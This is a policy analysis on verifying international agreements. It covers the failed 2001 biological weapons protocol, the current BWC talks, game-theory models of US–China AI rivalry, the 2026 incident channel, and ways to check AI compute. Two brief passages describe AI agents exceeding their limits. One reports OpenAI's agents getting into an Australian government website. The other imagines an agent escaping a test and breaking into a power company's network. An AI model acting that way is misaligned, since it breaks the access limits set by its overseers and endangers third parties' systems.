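On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. He argued that it would not catch cheats and would put defence work and trade secrets at risk.

The objection about cheats is strong. A government could keep its declared sites clean and do the forbidden work in a small, undeclared laboratory. Uneventful visits might then give other countries false confidence. Supporters of the protocol replied that it could be useful without catching every cheat. A government that wanted to misuse a declared vaccine plant would have had to maintain a cover story for visitors, while one that built a secret site would have had to pay for it and keep more people quiet. If another country's intelligence service found the site, that country would have had grounds to ask why it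 was not declared. Honest governments would have benefited too, because the prospect of a visit gives officials a reason to keep accurate records.

That September, the *New York Times* revealed several secret American projects that made the worry about defence work easier to understand. Officials had built a small germ factory from commercial parts to see whether a terrorist could do it, and the CIA had tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. The government said the projects were defensive and therefore legal. A foreign inspector might have disagreed, and even a friendly one would have learned which threats worried the United States. Critics answered that other countries would want this kind of secret work explained, since they too could build a bomblet in private and call it defence.

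Drug and biotechnology companies feared that inspections would expose their production methods and the microbes they had spent years improving, since a stolen sample of a microbe might reveal much of what made a product valuable. Supporters noted that the draft let a host cover equipment, restrict access and refuse sampling. Inspectors for the chemical weapons treaty had worked under similar rules since 1997, and several governments' trial visits to biological sites suggested that companies could protect their secrets.

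Stronger protection for secrets makes it easier to hide a weapons programme. American negotiators pushed for narrower declarations and weaker visits, and their government then rejected the protocol partly because it was too weak to verify compliance. The US position was consistent if no version of the protocol could have both protected secrets and verified compliance. The European governments that wanted to continue thought a modest check was better than none, though they also had biotechnology industries to protect and so had reason to worry about exposing secrets.

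#### Other countries' objections

Other countries besides the United States had doubts. Russia wanted agreed definitions and lists of agents with quantity limits, which other delegations feared would narrow the treaty's open-ended ban. Iran, China, India, Pakistan and others objected to export controls on biological equipment, particularly those coordinated by the Australia Group, an informal club of exporting countries. Several of them also wanted visits to be voluntary. Ambassador Meyer, who chairs the present talks, was posted to Brazil's disarmament delegation in Geneva during the last stages of the negotiation. According to CBW Events, he recalled in December 2024 that the members were still far apart at that time on many fundamental issues in the text.

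It is unclear whether the protocol would have succeeded without the American rejection, because once the United States had refused, no other country had to reveal whether it would have signed. Several delegations wanted to carry on, but the group could act only by consensus, so its work stopped. That December, on the last day of a review conference, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate. The other members would not agree, and the conference adjourned for a year. When it resumed, members settled for annual meetings on subjects such as national laws and disease surveillance, with no negotiation on verification.

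### The return of verification in 2022

Two decades later, in 2022, Russia claimed that the United States and Ukraine were running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories, which both denied. Russia asked the Security Council to investigate, and the Council refused. The convention had no standing inspectorate that could credibly test Russia's claim or clear the two countries. According to Longterm Wiki, the dispute was one of several events that led the convention's members to discuss verification again.

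That December the members' review conference created a working group to strengthen the treaty, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. The Biden administration called the outcome "a step forward" in a statement carried by EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*.

The treaty's permanent staff are too few to do any of this checking. The Implementation Support Unit, which the members created in 2006 with three posts, now has four. The organisation that enforces the chemical weapons treaty has several hundred staff, including inspectors. The unit organises meetings, collects the declarations and helps governments carry out the treaty. In December 2025 an intern edited the live draft on screen as delegates negotiated. CBW Events put the $600,000 cost of one proposed series of meetings at roughly 30% of the BWC's annual budget, which implies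 a total of about $2 million.

Discussion of verification was still at an early stage at the August 2025 session. Delegates broadly agreed that it should begin with national declarations to an international body, which would evaluate them. They disagreed about what should happen next, and they had no common list of the laboratories, factories or pathogen collections to be checked. Most were willing to create a second working group that would meet for 20 days a year to study the question.

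The negotiators had hoped to finish in 2025, the treaty's fiftieth year in force. By the end of the December session, they had agreed on about half of the draft report and had not reached the last pages. The annual meeting of all the members opened three days later and closed the same day, after Russia raised procedural objections for the third year in a row.

### The American proposal to use AI

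At the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, President Trump surprised many specialists by promising an American-led campaign to enforce the treaty, built around "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". No American president had publicly favoured verification in many years. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) urged other governments to spend less time on the details of the proposal and more on using the political opening.

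The proposal came with few details. Trump had spent less than two minutes on the subject, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a commentary by the arms control researcher Jean Pascal Zanders. Zanders had expected a real initiative to be followed by a concept note, a working paper or an official's explanation. None had appeared by the December meetings in Geneva, where Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno presented the idea at a lunchtime event. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among its questions. CBW Events took DiNanno's attendance as a sign of high-level interest but reported that many aspects of the proposal were unresolved.

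AI could plausibly help with some of the work by translating declarations, comparing them with earlier years, and looking for discrepancies with scientific papers, trade records or satellite images. A human analyst might then ask why a country had bought equipment for a laboratory it never declared. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that such help could build trust among members but could not create a verification regime they have not agreed to. A government would still have to let someone into the laboratory, or at least answer the analyst's question.

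Trust in the software would also be a problem. If the developers trained it on one country's classified intelligence, they would risk leaks, and other members might suspect them of bias. If nobody could explain why the software had flagged a site, the accused government would have an easy reason to dismiss the result. Some delegations already object to the use of publicly available information, which would be much of the software's input.

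The proposal has had little visible effect on the negotiations. In February 2026 the United States wanted to limit the study of verification to Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require countries to destroy old stocks. On the opening day of the August session, American delegates questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the text on verification. The only working paper by then was from Iran, on attacks on medical and biological facilities, according to CBW Events. The United States is more willing to talk about verification than it was in 2001, but it has not said what it would let others inspect.

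### The last week of negotiations

The working group agreed on much more text in 2026. By the end of August, delegates had accepted 93.5% of the draft, either formally or in informal talks, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). This figure overstates how close they are to a final agreement, because their acceptance of each paragraph depends on accepting the whole report. They can withdraw it if they can't agree on the remaining 6.5%.

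Some of the hardest passages to agree on concern trade. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a dispute between states that want easier access to biological materials, technology and expertise, and states that want to keep the right to refuse exports. Article X of the treaty commits members to cooperate for peaceful purposes, and some want verification to cover that commitment. An exporting state could then face questions about a refused licence as well as about its laboratories. The American proposal in February to limit the scope of verification would have excluded Article X, and many delegations resisted it. In August a Dutch facilitator found compromise wording, based on the treaty's ban, that settled most of the list of subjects for study.

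Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August that he was optimistic about December. But he warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding", because governments would not repeat four years of work. Some delegates have privately asked whether a different forum would work better. Guthrie, writing for CBW Events, considers the Geneva Protocol an obvious choice. The protocol would suit investigations of alleged use, but it does not ban possession.

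If the group succeeds, its report will go to the review conference due in 2027, whose dates members are to set at their annual meeting on 14–16 December. The conference could then create two new bodies, one for scientific advice and one for assistance to poorer countries, as well as the second working group on verification, but none of these would carry out inspections. Even if members began negotiating a new legal instrument now, a BWC organisation would probably be a decade or more away, according to CBW Events.

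### Why agreement on the goal was not enough

Almost all countries agree that biological weapons should not exist, but they have not agreed on how to check for them. The ban may even have attracted so many members because it required little of them. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted it during the Cold War, and neither had to open a laboratory to the other. Since the 1990s, governments have disagreed mainly about what they would have to show outsiders and what they would learn in return.

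Differing priorities are an obstacle in the dispute over exports, where poorer countries want technology and richer ones want control, but they do not explain the 2001 disagreement over inspections well. The United States and its European allies feared the same weapons and had similar industries, yet they reached opposite conclusions about the same draft. They disagreed mainly over whether imperfect inspections were worth the risk of revealing secrets. Because the draft needed consensus, one side's opposition was enough to block it.

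The protocol never took effect, so nobody knows whether its visits would have deterred a programme like Biopreparat or taught its managers to hide their work better. We therefore can't conclude from this case that the United States was wrong to reject the protocol.

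## Rivalry, and why leading states do not want to bind themselves

The governments that disagreed over inspections in 2001 included close allies. A global standard for frontier AI would have to include two rivals, the United States and China, whose companies train nearly all the leading models. Many American officials think that accepting limits on AI would help China overtake them. Their argument has four steps:

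1. More capable AI gives a country military and economic power.
2. A safety rule slows down the country that follows it.
3. A rival may promise to follow the same rule and then break it.
4. A country should therefore not bind itself.

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that Congress should not "hyper-regulate" AI "because we'll lose the race to China", according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

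### Whether the argument holds

The link between capability and power is clearest in cybersecurity, where a model that finds software flaws quickly can help an attacker. *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned in September that people could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models against China's critical infrastructure. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is similarly worried about Chinese models, which he says attackers are already using.

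But the country with the best model does not necessarily gain the most from AI. China is trying to get its cheaper, open models adopted widely, and a slightly weaker model used in every factory may be worth more than a better one used in a few laboratories. A capable system also brings power only while someone controls it. OpenAI, for example, gained nothing when its agents got into an Australian government website. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, Chen (2026) argues that winning the race would not protect the winner from AI's risks.

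Some rules would slow a country down more than others. A cap on computing power would slow a leading developer by design, while a duty to report incidents would take up a few employees' time. According to *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026), China already requires tests before a public chatbot can launch, yet its companies have models nearly as powerful as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. This is only modest evidence that rules do little to slow a country down, because the Chinese tests are mostly about content and do not limit training.

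The United States and China each fear that the other will cheat. The Associated Press reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said of China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked on its own companies. This condition is reasonable because the White House accord is unenforceable.

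Even if the first three steps are true, the conclusion follows only if losing ground to a rival is worse than the harm the rule would prevent. A government that expects an unsafe model to kill its own citizens may want to restrain its developers whatever the rival does. It can also promise to keep a limit for as long as the rival does.

#### Relative advantage

The extra assumption is about relative advantage, meaning how far one country is ahead of another, regardless of how well off each is. A government that cares mostly about its lead can reject a rule that would make both countries safer.

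Suppose American developers are eight months ahead of Chinese developers. If both countries agree never to build a model above a certain capability, the Chinese developers reach that ceiling eight months after the Americans and the lead disappears. If both countries freeze all development today, the American lead lasts as long as the freeze does. If both work at half speed, the Chinese developers need sixteen months to get to where the Americans are now.

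It is hard to design a pause that both leading and trailing states would consider neutral. The leader has reason to dislike a cap on how far states can advance, and the follower has reason to dislike a freeze that keeps it behind.

### Three games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help show what would have to change before two rivals would accept a limit. In the tables below, the United States and China each decide whether to bind themselves to a limit or race. Each cell gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second, and higher numbers are better. The numbers are only illustrative.

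#### Prisoner's dilemma

| | China binds | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US binds | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China binds itself, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by binding itself. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by binding itself. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both binding themselves. A promise alone doesn't help, because each country would do better by breaking it.

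The result can change if the countries face the same choice every year. Suppose each country binds itself for as long as the other does, but races forever once the other has raced. A country that breaks the limit gains 1 point that year (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every later year (1 instead of 3). Let *d* be the weight it gives to each year relative to the year before. The later losses add up to 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which exceeds the 1-point gain when *d* is greater than one-third. Most governments probably give next year at least that much weight.

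This solution works only if each country can tell when the other has cheated, and only if no single year decides the contest. Chan writes that the leading American companies are focused on using AI to build better AI, and believe this process may soon speed up dramatically. If a country could pull permanently ahead in one year, its rival would have no later chance to punish it for cheating. Trump has often said that the nation that leads in AI "wins", which suggests he thinks the contest has an end.

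#### Stag hunt

This game is named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together, or a hare each if they hunt alone.

| | China binds | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US binds | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| US races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here both states do best if both show restraint, perhaps because an unsafe race endangers the winner too. Neither wants to break the limit if the other keeps it, but each fears binding itself alone.

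Let *p* be the probability that China binds itself. If the United States binds itself, its expected payoff is 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*. If it races, its expected payoff is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Binding is better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, so the United States should bind itself only if it thinks China is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

Inspections and a record of kept promises could raise that probability. A rule that put a state at less of a disadvantage if it bound itself alone would require less trust. If binding alone were worth 1 point instead of 0, the required probability would fall from two-thirds to one-half.

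#### Deadlock

| | China binds | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US binds | 2, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 3, 1 |

In this version, the United States is ahead and expects to stay ahead, so it prefers open competition (3) to mutual restraint (2). China still prefers mutual restraint (3) to open competition (1).

If perfect inspectors could guarantee that neither country would be bound alone, the only options left would be for both to bind or both to race. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, each country would gain 2 points by agreeing to bind. In deadlock, the United States would lose a point by agreeing, so it would refuse even if it trusted China completely.

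A deal would need to change the payoffs. China gains 2 points from mutual restraint and the United States loses 1, so both could end up better off if China also gave up something else worth between 1 and 2 points to each country. The American payoffs would also change if the American lead shrank or if an accident convinced officials that racing was more dangerous than they had thought.

### Which game each government thinks it is in

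Trump's remarks fit deadlock best. According to KSL, he said on 29 September that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones. He said of the American lead, "I want to keep it that way". His wish to keep the lead would be a reason to refuse even if China kept every promise. Trump has also called warnings about an AI takeover a "hoax". If he believes that, he has little reason to give up anything for mutual restraint.

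Sacks gave a different reason, that nobody could check what China was doing. His objection fits a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, in which better verification could make a deal possible. Better inspection technology would meet his stated objection, though not Trump's, and it is unclear whether Sacks would then support a deal or turn to Trump's reason.

In November Trump was somewhat more open to safeguards, though not to international rules. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, he described AI as "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", and opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah. After meeting Xi the same day, he told reporters that they both thought at least minimal safeguards would be good. Asked what these would be, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým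 čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* from iDNES.cz. Trump may therefore see a limit on the pace of development as a deadlock but accept some smaller rules.

#### China's calls for cooperation

Chinese leaders ask for safety cooperation more often than American leaders do. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that China's internet regulator updated its AI safety framework in September, and that the framework warns of more sophisticated cyberattacks and of AI progress outpacing human control. It also reports that senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not asked for a slowdown.

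The government hasn't asked for one either. An analyst at the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies and saw AI as a "core sovereignty capability" (The News International, *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026).

Chan offers a plausible explanation. Chinese companies have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, so they think runaway self-improvement is a long way off. Chinese officials seem to agree, and worry more about political instability, deepfakes and people becoming dependent on chatbots. A slowdown would protect China against a danger it considers distant, but would take away its chance to catch up. If Chan is right, China's payoff from mutual restraint on pace is lower than the 3 in the deadlock table, and China may also prefer open competition. In that case, even a trade concession from either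 side might not be enough.

The two governments' fears overlap more on cyberattacks and loss of control, and a stag hunt is a more plausible model for those risks. But public statements are weak evidence of either country's real preferences. A country that is behind loses little by calling for cooperation, and may gain if the resulting rules restrain the leader. China's calls would be more convincing if they included a specific limit that its own developers would have to meet.

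### Export controls and the request for a pause

The best-known proposal for mutual restraint came with a demand that China would not accept. In his September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development worldwide and acknowledged that this "will require cooperation with China". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei also used the essay to ask the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely in other countries. OpenAI has also called for both cooperation on safety and protection of the American lead.

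The two requests are compatible from an American point of view. A country that is two years ahead, unlike one that is two weeks ahead, can spend several months on safety without being overtaken. Export controls could therefore give the United States time to be cautious even if China never agreed to anything. But the combination is a poor opening offer to China, because it asks the country that is behind to slow down and accept a permanent shortage of chips. Global Times called the plan a "Cold War playbook".

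The companies also have a commercial interest in holding back Chinese competitors, just as Nvidia, which has generally favoured some exports, has an interest in selling chips. These interests don't show that either side is wrong, but the companies' interest gives Chinese officials an easy reason to doubt the safety argument.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again with a rule that took effect on the day the two presidents met. It requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from renting them in data centres there. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt and that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

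The United States and China also disagree over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. American officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of using it to copy the abilities of American models. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation was normal in the industry and that the accusations showed the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

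These disputes make a shared limit harder to reach. If China expects the United States to restrict its access to chips whether or not it accepts a safety rule, it gains less by accepting the rule. Chinese developers also have reason to hide how much computing power they have and where they got their chips, information that a limit on training would require. The chip controls may also reduce China's fear of runaway AI, since Chan attributes the country's calm about that risk partly to its shortage of computing power.

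The controls could still help break a deadlock in negotiations if the United States offered to ease some of them in return for verified limits on training. Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen suggested that it was unwilling to do so. He said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the most advanced one China could buy, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

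### Evidence against the rivalry explanation

Some critics think the race with China is mostly an excuse. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* argues that technology executives and officials use the Chinese threat to justify an unpopular industry. It points out that Trump and Xi spent little of their September summit on AI, which is odd if the stakes are as high as both governments claim. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development, so the administration's preferences don't simply reflect the public's.

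The critics are probably right that the race story is useful to companies that want to avoid regulation. But the US government has restricted sales by Nvidia, one of the country's most valuable companies, to hold China back. It probably would not do this if officials thought the rivalry was only a slogan.

A bigger problem for the rivalry explanation is that governments do bind their own developers. The EU, California and China all have compulsory rules, although none has a promise from a rival to do the same. The four-step argument also does not explain why the United States rejects common rules with friendly countries on matters that would barely affect its lead. At APEC, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk", and the next day Trump rejected "globalist regulation" in any form. His administration objects to foreign authority over American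 companies as well as to losing to China, and the first objection would remain even if China were not competing.

### The incident channel and the Shenzhen meeting

The United States and China have agreed on a few things that do not require either to slow down. In May 2026 they agreed to pursue a dialogue on AI, but they made little progress over the summer. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, American officials proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. During the visit, the two governments agreed to a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House's summary does not define "incident".

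Such a channel could be useful without much trust. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A caller could quickly tell them that it was an accident, which systems the agent had reached and how to shut it out. They might not believe the caller at first, but they could check the technical details against what they saw on the network.

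However, the caller might reveal a weakness that the other side could exploit. Without an agreed definition of an incident, each government can decide that an awkward one doesn't count.

Negotiators were due to work out the details in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent and Chinese state media mentioned no definition, deadline or contact point in their accounts afterwards. The main addition was on military AI. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that competition between the countries would not affect this.

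His wording leaves the scope unclear, because he referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at others to "major" actions or operations. A drone that chooses its own target in a small skirmish would violate the broader version but perhaps not the narrower one. Neither country has offered to give up military AI. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June that the military use of AI was an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University (2026).

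The Shenzhen understanding resembles one from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That was a political statement with no inspections. It was easy to accept because neither leader had an obvious reason to let software start a nuclear war, and keeping a person in charge gave the other side no advantage. The Shenzhen understanding is broader and more demanding. Human approval can slow down a weapon in combat, so an army that expects its opponent to cheat has more reason to abandon this promise than the nuclear one.

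Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes a consultant who expects the two sides to start with easier subjects, such as farm trade, so they can show results and build trust.

### Rules that need not slow a leader

If a rule puts almost no burden on the leader, the second step of the argument fails, and the leader hardly has to choose between binding itself and racing. The size of the burden depends on what the rule requires. The assessments in the table are judgements.

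| Rule | Effect on the leader's pace | Effect on its lead |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Very small | Almost none |
| Protect models against theft | Small: more security checks for staff | Helps preserve it |
| Test models before release | Delays release, but training can continue | Small if the tests are quick |
| Hold back a model that fails a test | Large when a model fails | Large if a rival releases a similar model |
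| Limit computing power or the pace of development | Large by design | Depends on whether the limit is a freeze or a ceiling |

A requirement to protect AI models from theft is the clearest case of a safety rule that helps the leading state. It keeps dangerous models away from criminals and makes them harder for a rival to copy. The United States would have reason to impose it even if China did not.

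Testing is harder to judge. A month of tests delays the income from a new model and the improvements that come from watching people use it. But the developer can train the next model during that month, so the delay need not set back technical progress by as much. The developer loses far more if the tests find something dangerous and it must keep the model off the market, but tests that could never block a release would offer little protection.

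American officials object that even light rules may lead to stricter ones. This was Kratsios's worry about dialogue at the Security Council. It has some basis, since a limit on dangerous models would need common tests, and negotiators could write the limit more easily if those tests already existed. But a government could insist on the right to leave at short notice, which would do little harm to a scheme that only exchanges information.

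## Checking compliance, and what inspection exposes

Two governments that want the same rule may still refuse to sign it, because each doubts it would detect the other cheating or dislikes what foreign inspectors would learn. Both problems affect limits on what laboratories or data centres may do, but a duty to report incidents mostly avoids them.

### When cheating does not pay

Suppose a state gains *G* by secretly breaking an agreement and loses *S* if the others find out. The loss includes whatever they do in response, such as imposing sanctions or dropping their own restraint. If *p* is the probability that they find out, cheating costs the state *p* × *S* on average. It therefore does not pay when

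*p* × *S* > *G*

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 50, *p* must be greater than 10/50, or 20%, so inspectors can deter violations even if they would miss most of them. But if the gain is 40, they need to catch more than 80%, and if it is greater than 50, even certain detection is not enough. A government that expects the winner of an AI race to stay ahead for good may believe its gain from cheating would be that large.

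The loss also depends on whether anyone acts on what the inspectors find. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government usually avoids calling out violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If a state expects the others to respond to only half of the violations they discover, its expected loss when caught falls from 50 to 25. The required probability of detection then doubles to 40%.

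### What random inspections achieve

If an agreement covers 100 declared sites, one of which is breaking the rules, and inspectors visit ten at random each year, they have a 10% chance of visiting that site in any one year. Their chance of missing it five years in a row is 0.9^5, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of at least one visit.

With the gain of 10 and loss of 50, these inspections would deter a project that takes three years but not one that takes two, because the chance of a visit is 27% over three years and only 19% over two. To deter a one-year project, inspectors would have to visit 21 sites a year.

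These figures assume that inspectors recognise a violation whenever they visit the right site. If they recognise it only half the time, the yearly chance of detection falls to 5% and the five-year chance to about 23%. The figures also assume that the cheating happens at a declared site. Random visits to declared sites cannot find undeclared ones, so an agreement needs another way to look for those.

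A clean inspection record is weaker evidence of compliance than it seems. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is cheating at one of the declared sites. After five years of visits that find nothing, its estimate should fall only to about 20%, because a cheating site would have had a 59% chance of not being visited in that time.

Sampling works much better when a check is cheap to repeat. An auditor can find out whether a DNA supplier screens its orders by placing test orders for sequences of concern. If the supplier fails to screen one order in five, ten test orders have an 89% chance of exposing at least one failure. The auditor doesn't have to enter the building or see the supplier's secrets.

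### The limit on useful inspection

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states rarely limit their weapons because inspections reveal more than violations. Inspectors who check a military base for banned missiles also learn how to attack the base. According to the paper, fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why limits are so rare, since a state that wants to prove its honesty can let others inspect widely enough to notice any violation.

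Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. An agreement between them has to meet two requirements:

- The *transparency requirement* sets a minimum level of monitoring, below which cheating pays.
- The *security requirement* sets a maximum, above which the monitoring state learns so much that it would do better to exploit the information than to keep the agreement.

If the minimum is lower than the maximum, any level in between will support an agreement. If the minimum is higher, no level will, even though both states would benefit from one.

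For example, suppose satellites alone would detect a violation 10% of the time, adding visits to declared sites would raise this to 25%, and allowing visits anywhere at any time would raise it to 60%. The inspected state will accept only visits to declared sites. When the required probability of detection is 20%, the two states can agree on those visits. If the gain from cheating doubles to 20, the required probability rises to 40%. Only visits anywhere at any time would then be enough, and the inspected state refuses them.

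In the model, the two states would always reach a deal if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. Better ways of catching cheats therefore help less if they also reveal more information beyond compliance.

Coe and Vaynman support this with cases from Iraq, the years between the world wars, and the Cold War. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They did not limit military aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers and only inspectors could have told which it was making. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were.

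In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The final treaty had narrower inspections. For one missile factory, American negotiators devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

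The model assumes that some deal would leave both states better off, so it does not explain a deadlock, in which the leading state prefers open competition even to a limit that everyone keeps. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that the two sides must be open to a deal in principle before it makes sense to design a way to enforce it.

### Biology

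Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more intrusive when the thing to be limited is small, quick to make, possible to make at many sites, and similar to ordinary civilian activity. Biological weapons meet all four conditions. Iraq hid most of its biological programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, and outsiders discovered the hidden part only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

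Checking compliance in biology therefore requires extensive inspection, but governments will accept only limited inspection, as the American objections to the 2001 draft protocol showed. Coe and Vaynman's model includes only secrets that would help a rival in a war or an arms race, such as those of a biodefence laboratory. Governments also have reason to keep inspectors away from drug companies' commercial secrets.

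A device like the missile sensor would help less in checking compliance with the BWC. Inspectors could use a test that detects anthrax DNA in a sample and reveals nothing else about a company's microbes. But a positive result would not prove a violation, because the BWC, unlike the missile treaty, bans a purpose rather than an object that a sensor could recognise.

States could make checking easier by banning dual-use equipment. A ban on all large fermentation tanks would be fairly simple to enforce, but would also end the production of many vaccines and medicines. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this as a general dilemma for dual-use technology, because states want to curb military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses. Narrower duties avoid some of the problem, because an inspector can establish whether a laboratory has a licence, whether its inventory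 is complete or whether a supplier screens orders without judging anyone's intentions.

### What outsiders can see of AI

Training a frontier model takes large buildings full of specialised chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that outsiders can find most data centres that draw at least 10 megawatts, mainly with satellite images, unless someone has deliberately hidden them. A 10-megawatt site holds about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single study, in which software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is thin evidence, and that intelligence agencies may be able to see more.

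This limit can be compared with the thresholds in existing laws. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. If each chip averages 40% of that speed, 10,000 of them would need about a month to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and more than nine months to reach the American state laws' threshold of 10^26. So a developer would normally train a model covered by those laws at a site that other countries can see.

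Sales records also help to track AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has matched just 15% of the chips to particular buildings, but it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

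Seeing a data center does not tell an observer whether its chips are training a new model, answering customers' questions or simulating the climate. Electricity use gives a clue, but Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that nobody has published this method's false alarm rate. A method with a false alarm rate of 5% would produce 50 false accusations for every 1,000 innocent jobs. Coe and Vaynman note that false alarms make an agreement harder to sustain, since a state that may be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply.

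A finished model is even harder to track, because it is a set of files. Inspectors cannot tell how many copies exist or who has them by counting chips. Developers are also learning to get the same abilities from less computing power, so a limit based on computing power has to fall over time to cover the same dangers.

Each reduction in the threshold for inspection brings in more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A hundred random inspections a year would cover 10% of 1,000 sites but only 0.5% of 20,000.

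Inspections would also expose sensitive information. The chips that train a company's next model may sit near others that handle customers' data or government work, and a stolen copy of the model could be worth billions of dollars. The United States has more technical secrets to lose because it leads in AI, while China may worry more about exposing its chip supplies.

The United States and China also start with different amounts of information about each other. Epoch AI relies partly on building permits and company documents, which are easier to find in the United States. The estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres probably leaves out some Chinese ones. Coe and Vaynman found that during the Cold War, the United States thought its openness put it at a disadvantage, so it favoured inspections, while the more secretive Soviet Union resisted them. The United States and China could divide in the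 same way over AI inspections.

### Which methods are ready

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divides the problem into two parts. Inspectors have to establish that the declared work was what the developer said it was, and that no large undeclared work took place elsewhere. The paper covers uses of thousands of chips over several months and describes ways to check both parts, using features built into chips, devices attached to them, and information from people.

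The table sorts the main methods by how ready they are. It draws mostly on Ansari's ratings of 20 mechanisms and on Baker and colleagues.

| Method | What it can establish | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and public records | Where most large data centres are | In use |
| Inspection on site | Which chips are present | Usable now, but intrusive |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | What staff know about undeclared work | Usable now; effectiveness unclear |
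| Electricity and cloud billing records | Roughly how much computing a site or customer used | Companies already collect them for other reasons |
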